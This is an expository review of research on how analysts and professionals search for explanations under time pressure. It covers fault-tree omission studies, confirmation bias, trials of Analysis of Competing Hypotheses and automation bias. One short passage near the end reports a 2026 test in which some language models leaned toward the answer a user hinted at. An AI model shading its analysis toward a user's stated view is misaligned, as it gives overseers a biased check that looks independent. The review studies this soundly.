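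People who fail to update their beliefs can also miss a danger. Neuroscience News' *Stress Diminishes Our Capacity to Sense New Dangers* describes an experiment in which people learned which images preceded an electric shock, and then the researchers switched the images. Stressed participants responded less strongly than others to the formerly safe image that now signalled a shock. An analyst who had decided that a convoy was on exercise could likewise be slow to notice it had become a threat.

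Experiments on students may not predict how professionals behave. In another of Ask's studies, students each received one of two hypotheses about a homicide and interpreted the evidence to fit it. The 50 investigators in the same study read the evidence as incriminating regardless of which hypothesis they received. They seem to have already had their own explanation in mind, and a machine's suggestion might not easily change it.

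### A list with causes missing

The closest parallel to a machine that supplies explanations is an experiment that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1978. It used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full tree for "car fails to start" had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh labelled "All Other Problems". Participants imagined 100 delays caused by a car that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches.

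Some participants saw a pruned tree with only three named branches and "All Other Problems". The instructions warned them that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Anyone who noticed that the ignition was missing could have put ignition failures under "other". If participants had fully accounted for the omissions, they would have put under "other" everything that the full-tree group assigned to the missing branches.

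*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports an experiment in which students used a fault tree to estimate why cars fail to start. The 93 students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "other" causes. Another 29 saw a tree that left out the starting system, ignition and mischief. Their figure for "other" should have been 46.8%, but it was only 14.0%. They instead attributed more failures to the causes they could see, such as the battery, which they gave 43% compared with 26% in the full-tree group.

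In the full-tree group, the battery, fuel, other engine problems and "other" together accounted for 61.1% of failures. If a person forgot every other cause and scaled those four shares up to 100%, the battery's share would be 43% (26.4 divided by 61.1) and the share for "other" would be 13% (7.8 divided by 61.1). The students' actual answers were 43% and 14%, almost exactly as if starters and ignitions did not exist. Support theory describes this mistake, in which an explanation drops out of the total.

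The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average:

| Group and missing branches | People | "Other" if they forgot the missing causes | "Other" they gave | "Other" if they fully allowed for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 13% | 14% | 47% |
| Students: battery, fuel, other engine | 26 | 17% | 23% | 61% |
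| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 10% | 22% | 44% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. Richards Heuer, who retold the experiment for intelligence analysts in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), thought the effect was much greater among non-mechanics. Heuer's view fits the figures better. With the same branches missing, mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while students moved 16%. Expertise helped, but even mechanics, who knew that ignitions fail, left more than half of the missing share out of "other".

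The format of a list matters as well as its contents. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; reprint of the 1978 paper) reports that people thought a cause more important when a fault tree split it into two branches. A language model that listed "missile casings" and "rocket fins" separately, but put all dual-use machinery on one line, might therefore make weapons seem more likely. In a follow-up study, people who saw a tree with some branches removed also thought a car less likely to fail to start. An analyst with a short list of ways an attack could begin might similarly underestimate the chance of any attack.

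It is less clear why people neglect what a list leaves out. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible reasons. People may fail to think of the missing causes. They may be unsure which branch of the fault tree a cause belongs to, since a corroded battery terminal could count as a battery problem or a starting problem. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Such trust could be sensible, because if a competent mechanic omits a cause, that is some evidence that it is rare. Whether it is equally sensible to trust software depends on how the software chose its list, which users seldom know.

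The experiment's groups were small, especially those of the mechanics, 13 of whom saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one. The "correct" figure for "other" came from the full-tree group's answers, not from repair records, so the experiment shows that judgments depend on the list but not which list gives the better answer. Participants also estimated percentages rather than investigating a car. But nobody threatened or hurried them, so an incomplete list can narrow people's thinking without any stress. The experiment did not test whether stress makes this worse.

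### When a fast, narrow search is a skill

Some psychologists object to treating a short search as a failure. Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about past decisions at fires and found that they rarely compared options. They recognised a type of situation, thought of an action that usually worked, imagined carrying it out, and looked for another only if they foresaw a problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab found something similar when they asked handball players to watch video of an attack and name possible moves. The first move players thought of tended to be better than the later ones, so a player who kept thinking risked replacing a good move with a worse one. Johnson and Raab called the strategy "take the first".

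Both findings concern choosing what to do, whereas an analyst has to work out what someone else is doing. Belling, Suss and Ward (2015) studied both tasks under time limits in *The effect of time constraint on anticipation, decision making, and option generation*. Related work by the same group found support for "take the first" only when people chose their own response. When they predicted what others would do, the results fitted a different theory, in which skilled people keep a detailed picture of the situation in memory and draw possibilities from it. The evidence that a first idea is usually good is therefore weaker for predicting others' actions, which is the task more like intelligence analysis.

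John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson found in experiments that people facing a deadline first worked faster, then concentrated on the more important information, and under severe pressure switched to simpler rules. Their computer simulations suggested that simplifying under pressure can be sensible, because a simple rule applied to every option often leads to better choices than a thorough one that the deadline cuts off halfway. Suppose an analyst has three explanations for a convoy (an attack, an exercise or a garrison relief), four items of evidence, and time for only six of the twelve comparisons. If the analyst checks all four items against "attack" and two against "exercise", the garrison relief goes unexamined. Checking the two most telling items against all three explanations takes just as long and keeps every explanation under review.

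A hurried person can therefore use less evidence without considering fewer explanations, but people do not always do so. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* cites research in which people under time pressure searched less deeply across alternatives and relied more on negative information. Relying more on negative information could be a reasonable way to avoid disaster, or it could give an alarming explanation too much weight.

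Deadlines can also prevent harmful delay. *How time pressure improves decision making in emergencies* (Fradera, 2015) describes a two-day exercise in which nearly 200 professionals from 14 agencies responded to a simulated aircraft crash on a city. When a problem needed more than two agencies to respond, a sense of time pressure made successful action more likely. However, the organisers measured whether the agencies acted, and most of the agencies presumably agreed on what had happened, so the result may not apply to analysts who are still searching for an explanation.

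Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgment, later agreed that expert intuition should be trusted only when the same signs reliably mean the same things and the expert has had the chance to learn from feedback. A fire commander who directs water at the wrong room sees within minutes that the fire is still burning. An analyst who reports "exercise" may not learn the truth for months, if ever. The army being watched may also have deliberately copied the signs of an exercise so that the analyst will choose the explanation that first comes to mind from experience.

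Experience doesn't guarantee that investigators will look beyond their first explanation. Ivar Fahsing, a Norwegian police researcher, gave two invented cases to 60 Norwegian and 60 English officers, some newly qualified and some experienced in murder cases. The English experts did almost twice as well as the Norwegians, according to the German science news service idw, and most of the Norwegian investigators became fixed on their first hypothesis about who was guilty. Fahsing reports in *The Making of an Expert Detective* that Norwegian novices did marginally better than Norwegian veterans. England and Wales required detectives on serious cases to pass a certification programme that other countries lacked. The two police forces differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that the programme made the difference, but it suggests that experience helps most when detectives are taught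 how to use it.

### From minutes in a laboratory to days in a crisis

Experiments can show that pressure itself changes how people search, because the researchers decide who experiences it. It is harder to say whether the change would last through a crisis. A threat of electric shock ends with the session, whereas an analyst in a three-day crisis gets tired, receives new reports and hands over to colleagues. The effect might even reverse, because people can experience stress in different ways. *Decisions Under Distress* distinguishes challenge, in which people find a situation demanding but believe they can cope, from threat, in which the demands seem to exceed their resources. A trained crisis team might feel challenged by a situation that would make a student feel threatened.

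Evidence from longer decisions is thin and mixed. Tait (1986), in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, surveyed executives at 263 manufacturing companies that had opened or expanded plants, or planned to. The survey tested the theory that people consider information most carefully under moderate stress. Of four measures of careful thinking, only the number of alternatives considered showed the expected pattern, and only weakly. Executives describing an old decision may misremember both their stress and the alternatives they considered. Dando and Ormerod (2017) avoided that problem by using decision logs written during real investigations to study how British detectives formed hypotheses. They found that experienced and less experienced officers used the logs differently, and that the logs had serious limitations as an aid to investigation.

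More time helps only if people use it to look for explanations they haven't considered. Suppose a hurried shift has a 30% chance of overlooking the correct explanation. If three shifts each start from the raw reporting and think independently, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. If the second and third shifts only work from the first shift's list of explanations, the chance remains 30%.

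## Experiments with intelligence analysts

Researchers have tested intelligence analysts for confirmation bias since at least the 1980s, with mixed results. Nearly all gave the analysts a fixed list of explanations and measured how they weighed the evidence, so the experiments reveal more about confirmation bias than about how many explanations analysts think of.

### First judgments and later evidence

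Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, gave army intelligence analysts a battlefield scenario. Working in pairs, the analysts chose the most likely of three routes for an enemy attack and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three batches of reports, with 15 in each. In each batch, three supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral.

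The analysts' confidence was generally high and tended to rise, whichever route they had chosen. They usually noticed when a report contradicted their choice, but they gave it less weight than a supporting report, often treated it as neutral, and sometimes dismissed it as enemy deception. Some rise in confidence could be reasonable, because no report favoured the third route. The unequal weighting is harder to defend, since an enemy who plants false reports could just as easily plant ones that support the analyst's choice.

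Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, looked for the same pattern in a larger problem. They asked 24 employees of a research company, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, what caused an explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. The three possible explanations were that a crewman rammed the powder bags too hard, that friction produced a spark, or that the gun captain planted a device. Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round.

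Participants took evidence to mean the opposite of what the researchers thought it meant in only 14 of 984 ratings. Instead, they gave more weight to evidence for the explanation they already preferred. Confidence in an explanation correlated with the rating of the next round's evidence for it at 0.47 among people without analysis experience and 0.23 among those with it. Experience seems to have reduced the bias without removing it. However, the calculation counted each of the 24 people nine times (three explanations in three rounds), which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) later published the experiment in a journal under the same title.

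The way a screen presents evidence can also affect which evidence people notice. In *Human Factors of the Confirmation Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, Cook and Smallman (2008) found that graphical displays reduced the attention naval personnel paid to confirming evidence.

A more recent experiment found little confirmation bias in most participants. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets problems with two hypotheses and evidence already scored for and against each. In one problem, hypothesis A had 9 points for it and 10 against, while hypothesis B had 6 for and 4 against. Participants who counted only the supporting points would choose A, while those who also counted the opposing points would choose B. From this and a second problem, the researchers inferred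 that 66% of participants balanced both kinds of evidence, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on contrary evidence.

These figures can be reconciled with the 1989 results. The Dutch participants had no first judgment to defend, and the researchers had already decided what each item meant and how strongly it counted. Tolcott's analysts made their errors when they judged the strength of a new report themselves, after committing to a route.

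Intelligence analysts may be about as prone as other people to confirmation bias and serial position effects, in which the first or last items a person reads have too much influence. In the chapter *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, the researcher Martha Whitesmith combined earlier experiments on serial position effects and found no compelling evidence that either bias works differently in intelligence analysis. The amount of information, reliance on memory and accountability probably mattered more.

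### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, step by step

Richards Heuer designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from collecting support for one favourite explanation. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he called it "a surprisingly effective, proven process" and recommended it for controversial questions, where analysts may want a record of what they considered. A later version of the procedure has these steps:

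1. List all the possible explanations.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a table with explanations across the top and evidence down the side. Score how well each item fits each explanation, from +2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent).
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to distinguish the explanations.
5. Add up only the negative scores. The explanation with the least against it is the most likely.
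6. Check whether the answer would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future events that would support or undermine them.

Suppose an analyst applies this to the forty lorries driving towards a border at night:

| Evidence | Attack | Exercise | Garrison relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorries heading for the border | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Large fuel deliveries nearby | +2 | 0 | −2 |
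| Soldiers left their ammunition behind | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| No exercise on the calendar | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Total of negative scores** | **−2** | **−1** | **−3** |

The first row fits all three explanations equally well, so the analyst can delete it. "Exercise" has the least evidence against it, so it ranks first. But if the analyst added up every score, including the positive ones, "attack" would rank first with +2, ahead of "exercise" with +1 and "garrison relief" with −2.

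Evidence for an explanation can still help it when positive scores are ignored. A captured order to attack would add nothing to the score for "attack", but it would count heavily against the other two explanations. The rule loses information when evidence fits one explanation very well and another only moderately. The fuel deliveries, for example, favour "attack" over "exercise" but count against neither.

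### Whether ACH helps

Air Force Master Sergeant Robert Folker ran one of the first tests of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reported that he found a significant advantage for ACH over less formal approaches. Cheikes and colleagues describe his results as mixed because ACH helped analysts find the right answer to one of his two problems but not the other.

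The USS Iowa experiment, in which half of the participants used ACH, also gave mixed results. The researchers had arranged the evidence so that the early rounds favoured the ramming accident and the planted device, but friction ended with the least evidence against it. Participants using ACH raised their confidence in friction from 23 to 32 points, and the others lowered theirs from 30 to 29, but this difference could easily have been due to chance. Among people without analysis experience, ACH greatly reduced the tendency to give more weight to evidence for a preferred explanation (a correlation of 0.19, against 0.77 without ACH). It had no detectable effect on people with experience. These comparisons were between groups of five and seven people.

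Whitesmith tested the version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) that the Cabinet Office teaches British intelligence staff, using a disguised case based on the pre-war intelligence about Iraqi weapons. ACH made no significant difference to how many participants showed confirmation bias or serial position effects. The possibility that a source was lying most influenced how credible participants found the information. According to a reader's notes on the annotation site Hypothesis (2024), her participants were seven people from British intelligence and 39 staff and students at King's College London. An experiment that small is more likely to miss a medium-sized benefit than to detect it, so her result doesn't rule out that ACH helps somewhat.

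The most detailed trial with working analysts is by Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. They randomly assigned 50 British analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, to half a day of ACH training before the task or to none until afterwards. The task was to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man (such as his language and whether he had a job), and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. The researchers could calculate the right answer from this information.

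Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami separately analysed the probabilities that the same analysts gave for each tribe. The last two rows below come from that analysis:

| Measure | Trained in ACH | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
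| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |

ACH made the analysts more thorough but not more accurate. The trained group looks slightly worse in the last two rows, though those differences could be due to chance. ACH did help analysts judge which facts were useful. The correlation between their ratings and the facts' real value was 0.68, compared with 0.17 in the untrained group. But among the trained analysts, those who judged the facts well gave no more accurate probabilities than those who judged them badly.

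The neglect of population shares may explain part of this. The evidence raised the probability that the man was an Acanda from 5% to 8%, and that he was a Conda from 30% to 46%. Both probabilities grew by roughly half, so the evidence fitted the two tribes about equally well. Conda was the right answer mainly because there were six times as many Condas as Acandas. ACH has no step to account for how common each explanation was to begin with, so an analyst who follows it faithfully has little reason to prefer either tribe.

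Most of the trained analysts did not follow ACH as taught. Only five of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as ACH requires, while 19 added up both consistent and inconsistent evidence. The trial therefore tested what analysts do after ACH training, which is what an agency paying for the training needs to know, but not the procedure as Heuer designed it. The Dutch experiment gives some reason to think that the analysts were right to depart from the procedure. In that experiment, 98% of the participants who balanced both kinds of evidence changed their answer when they learned that the evidence for it came from less credible sources, compared with only a third of those who relied on inconsistent evidence alone.

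### Correcting and combining the probabilities

In both groups, the probabilities for the four tribes totalled far more than 100%, as support theory predicts. When the researchers asked only whether the man's tribe was friendly or hostile, the two answers totalled close to 100%. Karvetski and Mandel point out in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that ACH has no check for this error, because it never makes the probabilities explicit.

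A statistician can correct the error afterwards without asking the analyst anything. If an analyst gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which total 120%, the smallest adjustment that brings the total to 100% subtracts five points from each. Doing this for all 50 analysts cut their average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of the whole group cut it to 9 points, and averaging groups of three achieved most of that improvement.

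The improvement was this large largely because the analysts' answers were so inaccurate. Ignoring the evidence and giving each tribe 25% would have produced an average error of 13.5 points, less than that of the individual analysts even after correction. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, but only averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the four tribes more accurately. The analysts therefore did know something about the tribes, and combining their answers made that knowledge easier to detect.

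### Weaknesses in the matrix

Analysts using ACH are supposed to list every explanation, but the method gives them no way to find one they haven't thought of. The convoy matrix, for example, leaves out deception with empty lorries. That explanation fits all four items of evidence, so it would have no negative scores and would beat "exercise". The matrix might make the omission harder to notice, as the incomplete fault trees did for the car mechanics.

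Few trials have tested whether analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) leads people to consider more hypotheses. Dhami and colleagues describe a study of 27 junior engineers by Kretz and others, in which ACH users did not consistently generate more hypotheses than people using either of two other techniques. In Dhami and colleagues' own trial, all the untrained analysts and 23 of the 25 trained ones identified the four tribes. But the instructions had named the tribes, so ACH could not have helped analysts identify them.

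The scoring also treats each row as separate evidence. Suppose the analyst reads that no exercise is on the calendar, then finds the same claim in a newspaper and in an AI-written summary. If the analyst enters all three in the matrix, "exercise" falls from −1 to −3 and "attack" ranks first. This is the same double counting as in the freighter example. Working through the matrix one row at a time makes it harder to notice that two rows have the same origin.

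Small differences in judgment can also change the result. If a colleague scored the abandoned ammunition as −1 for "attack" instead of −2, "attack" and "exercise" would tie. ACH does not define the difference between "inconsistent" and "highly inconsistent", and only one of the 25 British analysts trained in ACH applied the scores consistently from one item to the next.

The layout of ACH may also be a weakness. In another part of the 2024 study, Dhami and colleagues gave 161 university students and staff the same evidence in different formats. When explanations were listed across the top, as ACH recommends, 62% chose the answer that suggested they had counted only supporting evidence. The figure was 39% when explanations were listed down the side, which let people read all the evidence about one explanation in a single line, and 67% for plain text. Changing the layout would be easy, but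 the change still needs to be tested on analysts.

The most obvious problem with ACH for a hurried analyst is the time it takes. Four tribes and 12 facts require 48 scores. Three explanations and 60 items of evidence require 180, which take an hour and a half at half a minute each. Britain's Ministry of Defence nevertheless gives ACH a prominent place in its handbook *Quick Wins for Busy Analysts*. In the handbook's version, analysts score how likely the evidence would be if each explanation were true, then add up all the scores. This departs substantially from Heuer's rule, though analysts who use this version presumably believe they are doing ACH.

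### What the trials left untested

Defenders of ACH can reply that half a day's training and a well-defined puzzle are a poor test of a method for large, confusing problems. At work, analysts may spend weeks on a question, and they aren't given a complete list of explanations with exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues answer that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a hard one, where sources may lie and evidence may be missing.

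That answer is persuasive about ACH's scoring, since missing data won't make a crude scoring rule more accurate, but less so about the other things ACH is supposed to do. The puzzle supplied every explanation, so it couldn't test whether ACH helps people think of more, and its 12 facts put little strain on memory. Heuer also expected the matrix to help groups find the source of their disagreements, but the limited evidence on that is discouraging. In a study by Convertino and others, nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. All nine showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger in groups whose members had started with similar beliefs.

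Wilcox and Mandel's *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) found only six experiments on ACH. It concluded that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, although parts of it might be useful. It advised agencies not to make ACH compulsory. Because the experiments were small, the evidence against a large benefit is stronger than the evidence of harm.

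None of these trials recreated the time pressure of a crisis. The Dutch participants had no time limit, the British analysts had a morning or an afternoon, and the USS Iowa participants worked by email in a single sitting of up to two hours. An analyst with twenty minutes might abandon the matrix, as some people do even without such pressure. In an experiment with 191 law students, only about a third of those trained in ACH used the matrix, and another study reported that army intelligence officers resisted ACH even after repeated instructions to use it.

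### ACH with language models

Language models could overcome the objection that the method takes too long, because a model can fill in 180 cells in moments. They might also supply the missing column by proposing another hypothesis. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested 15 models on 988 cases from fields such as accident investigation, finance and medicine. They took reports by human experts, removed the conclusions, and asked the models to propose hypotheses worth investigating. Another language model then compared the results, partly on how many different possibilities they covered. The hypotheses from three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, ranked above those drawn from the experts' own reports.

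The experts had written those reports to defend a conclusion, not to list every possibility, so the comparison favours the models somewhat. Still, it suggests that a model could have proposed the empty lorries. Teaching structured techniques, including ACH, had no consistent effect across the models. A procedure meant to compensate for the limits of human memory may be less useful to a system that can process all the evidence at once.

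If a model fills in the matrix, the scores could also be biased towards the analyst's own opinion. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports that, in a test of 14 models, those most likely to reach correct conclusions under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed by pressure towards a particular answer. An analyst who mentions suspecting an attack before asking for the scores may therefore get a table that leans towards "attack" but looks like an independent check. Asking for the explanations and scores before giving an opinion would avoid this particular problem without taking more time.

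## Experiments with automated warnings and recommendations

The first experiments on automation bias took place in simulated cockpits. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight, some with the help of a computer that warned of problems and recommended actions. Students with the computer missed about 41% of the problems it failed to warn them about, while students without it missed about 3%. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students took that action about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted the recommendation and the students had learned that the gauges were always right.

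Airline pilots made similar errors in a simulator experiment that Mosier and colleagues published in 1998. The pilots received a false warning of an engine fire while their other instruments showed a healthy engine. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, and many later remembered a second sign of fire that the simulator had never shown. They may have been justifying their decision, but the false memories could also reflect confirmation bias, with the automated warning as the source of the initial belief.

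Both experiments counted errors, which leaves open whether the pilots ever considered a false alarm.

### The routes pilots explored

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, measured something closer to the hypothesis set. They asked thirty airline pilots to replan flights around bad weather while thinking aloud, so that they could follow the routes each pilot considered as well as the one each pilot chose. Ten pilots used each of three versions of a planning system:

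| Version | What the computer did |
|---|---|
| Sketching only | Calculated fuel, arrival time and best altitudes for routes the pilot drew |
| Sketching and limits | Also found the shortest route within the pilot's limits on turbulence and rain, when asked |
| Automatic | Also suggested a route with no turbulence or rain as soon as it detected a problem |

In the first case, a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, was heading for a line of thunderstorms too tall to fly over. One pilot with the sketching-only version drew a route to the north and then one to the south. While drawing the southern route, he realised the storms might drift further south than forecast, so he moved the route to allow for this. He then saw that the southern route was much longer and chose the northern one.

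A pilot using the second version had decided to go north before consulting the computer. He asked for a route with at most light turbulence and rain, received a northern one, compared it with the original flight plan and accepted it. A third pilot, whose computer had suggested a northern route before he did anything, started by evaluating that suggestion.

North was the better direction, so ignoring the south did no harm in this case. In the third case, the computer suggested a poor route because its program treated the weather forecast as certain. All the pilots knew that forecasts can be wrong. The researchers tested whether pilots who received the suggestion automatically would fail to use that knowledge, and some did. The early suggestion affected which routes pilots explored and chose. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, but more experience was not associated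 with better performance.

The experiment by Layton and colleagues is unusually direct evidence that a machine's early answer can change which alternatives professionals examine. The number of routes a pilot drew is not a good measure of this effect, however. The researchers expected the sketching-only group to draw more routes partly because finding an efficient one by hand takes several attempts. Five slightly different northern routes are variations on one idea, so they don't resemble rival explanations in the way that a northern and a southern route do.

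A suggestion can also add an idea. In the second case, strong headwinds made the southern route slow, and a pilot who had overlooked them could have benefited from seeing a northern route on the screen. The experiment is also limited as an analogy for intelligence work because each group had only ten pilots, the researchers did not vary time pressure, and the pilots were choosing a route rather than looking for an explanation.

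### Measuring how far people move towards advice

Most later experiments ignore the alternatives people consider and measure how much advice changes their answers. When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. The score is negative if the person moves away from the advice and above 1 if the person goes past it. If the advice equals the person's first answer, the formula divides by zero and gives no score, so it can't measure the influence of machine advice that matches what the user already thought.

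Some researchers use a modified version that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left between the final answer and the advice. The modified version ignores direction. Suppose an analyst first puts the chance of an attack at 40% and a machine then says 60%:

| Final answer | Weight of advice | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
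| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 30% | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 2 | 0.67 |

In the second row, the analyst has reacted against the machine, but the modified version records some reliance on it.

A high weight is not necessarily a bias. If the person and the machine make independent errors, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight for the advice is:

(person's typical error)² / [(person's typical error)² + (machine's typical error)²]

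The best weight to give a machine's estimate is 0.5 when the person and the machine are equally accurate, and 0.8 when the person's typical error is twice the machine's. People usually move less than they should. According to research that *Stuck on Suggestions* reviews, they move about 30% of the way towards advice on average, though general practitioners who received an AI system's estimates of cancer risk moved about 54%.

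### Pathologists against the clock

*Stuck on Suggestions* used the modified measure to study the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown. These images blurred after 7.5 seconds, but the experts could still answer after the countdown ended. The AI was a real system that was accurate on about half of the images and made large errors on some of the others.

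Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. They used the strict measure of automation bias, counting only correct estimates that became wrong after wrong advice.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
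| Reliance on AI (modified weight of advice) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct estimates that became wrong | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The AI made the experts more accurate on average, with or without the countdown, but it also led them into some new mistakes. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert moved to the AI's side of the 25% threshold. The move corrected a mistake in 29 cases and created one in 38. These new mistakes made up about 7% of all aided estimates, compared with 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies.

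The 7% is hard to interpret because the 560 estimates include many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must have been higher among cases where the expert was initially correct and the AI was wrong. But no group repeated the task without AI, and a pathologist who says 24% one week might say 27% two weeks later without any help, so some of the 38 mistakes may not have been caused by the AI.

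Time pressure did not make these mistakes more frequent. It seemed to make them larger, but the eight-point difference could easily be due to chance, since it compares 19 cases with 19 others and the errors varied widely within each group. There is stronger evidence that reliance increased from 0.48 to 0.54, because that comparison uses nearly all the estimates and the increase was statistically significant.

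That increase may have been sensible, because the countdown made the experts' unaided estimates worse and so gave them more reason to rely on the AI. If the AI's typical error was 14 points (an invented figure), the formula for the best weight gives 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Other plausible figures change both weights but leave a similar gap between them. The measure may also exaggerate the increase. The experts' first estimates of the images shown with the countdown seem to have been hurried too, and if hurried estimates are less consistent, the modified measure will count some of that inconsistency as movement towards the AI's estimate.

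Other experiments have produced conflicting results on time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one in which people relied more on automation when short of time and another in which they relied on it less. In a third, on AI predictions of students' performance, people with less time adjusted the AI's predictions less. The results may conflict because using advice also takes time. An analyst can accept a one-word label immediately, but may skip a page of reasoning when a report is due in five minutes.

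The timing of the machine's answer could also matter. According to Kruglanski's theory of the need for closure, pressure increases reliance on a machine only when people see its answer before forming a view. In their second round, the pathologists saw the AI's estimate together with the image, and few probably remembered their answers from two weeks earlier. Their greater reliance under pressure fits the theory, but the experiment had no comparison group that committed to an answer just before seeing the AI's.

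More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. However, those who were more confident during the second round relied on it more. The AI also raised average confidence from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale. A commander who treats an analyst's confidence as a sign of independent judgment could be misled if part of that confidence comes from the AI.

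Experience may offer less protection if people gain it while using AI. Bengio and colleagues report a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after they had worked with it for several months. The aid's reliability also matters. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The pathologists' AI made frequent and sometimes obvious errors, so people might check a better system less.

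### When the machine repeats a person's mistake

An AI system can also do harm by agreeing with someone who is wrong, which *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) calls false confirmation. The paper appears to use the same experiment, since the 28 participants, the 20 images and the procedure all match. It is therefore a second analysis of the pathologists' answers and should not count as independent support for the first.

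The researchers began with cases in which the expert's first and final estimates and the AI's estimate were all too high or all too low. For every ten points between the AI's estimate and the expert's first, the expert's final estimate was about six points from the AI's. The researchers took this as a sign that experts follow a machine more closely when its estimate agrees with theirs. But an expert who always moved 40% of the way towards the AI's estimate would produce the same result, because a ten-point gap would shrink to six.

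Rosbach and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a second analysis, which compared wrong estimates where the AI had been within 15 points of the expert's first answer with wrong estimates where it had been further away:

| | AI close to first estimate | AI far from first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 78 | 139 |
| Influence of the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Influence of the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
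| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The AI had more influence when it roughly agreed with the expert. However, the two groups differed in other ways, including that the researchers required the AI to be wrong only in the first. It is also hard to tell which of two close estimates influenced the final answer. If an expert says 30%, the AI says 35% and the expert ends at 34%, the AI has had a large proportional influence but has changed the answer by only four points.

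The difference in confidence may matter more. Experts were more confident when the machine's wrong answer was close to their own wrong answer. Agreement between two sources is normally a good reason for confidence, but not if they tend to make the same mistakes. For example, an image classifier and an analyst could both mistake a decoy for a missile launcher because both rely on its outline.

Rosbach and colleagues describe two other medical experiments with similar results. In one, psychologists were more willing to accept AI recommendations that matched their own judgment. In the other, by Rosenbacke, doctors assessed patients' risk of recurring ear infections, and almost none of them changed a wrong diagnosis after an AI system had agreed with it. These cases accounted for two-thirds of all the errors in the study. The AI didn't necessarily cause them all, since the doctors might have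 kept many of the wrong diagnoses without it. But its agreement removed an opportunity to correct them, because a doctor has little reason to consider another diagnosis when a second opinion supports the first.

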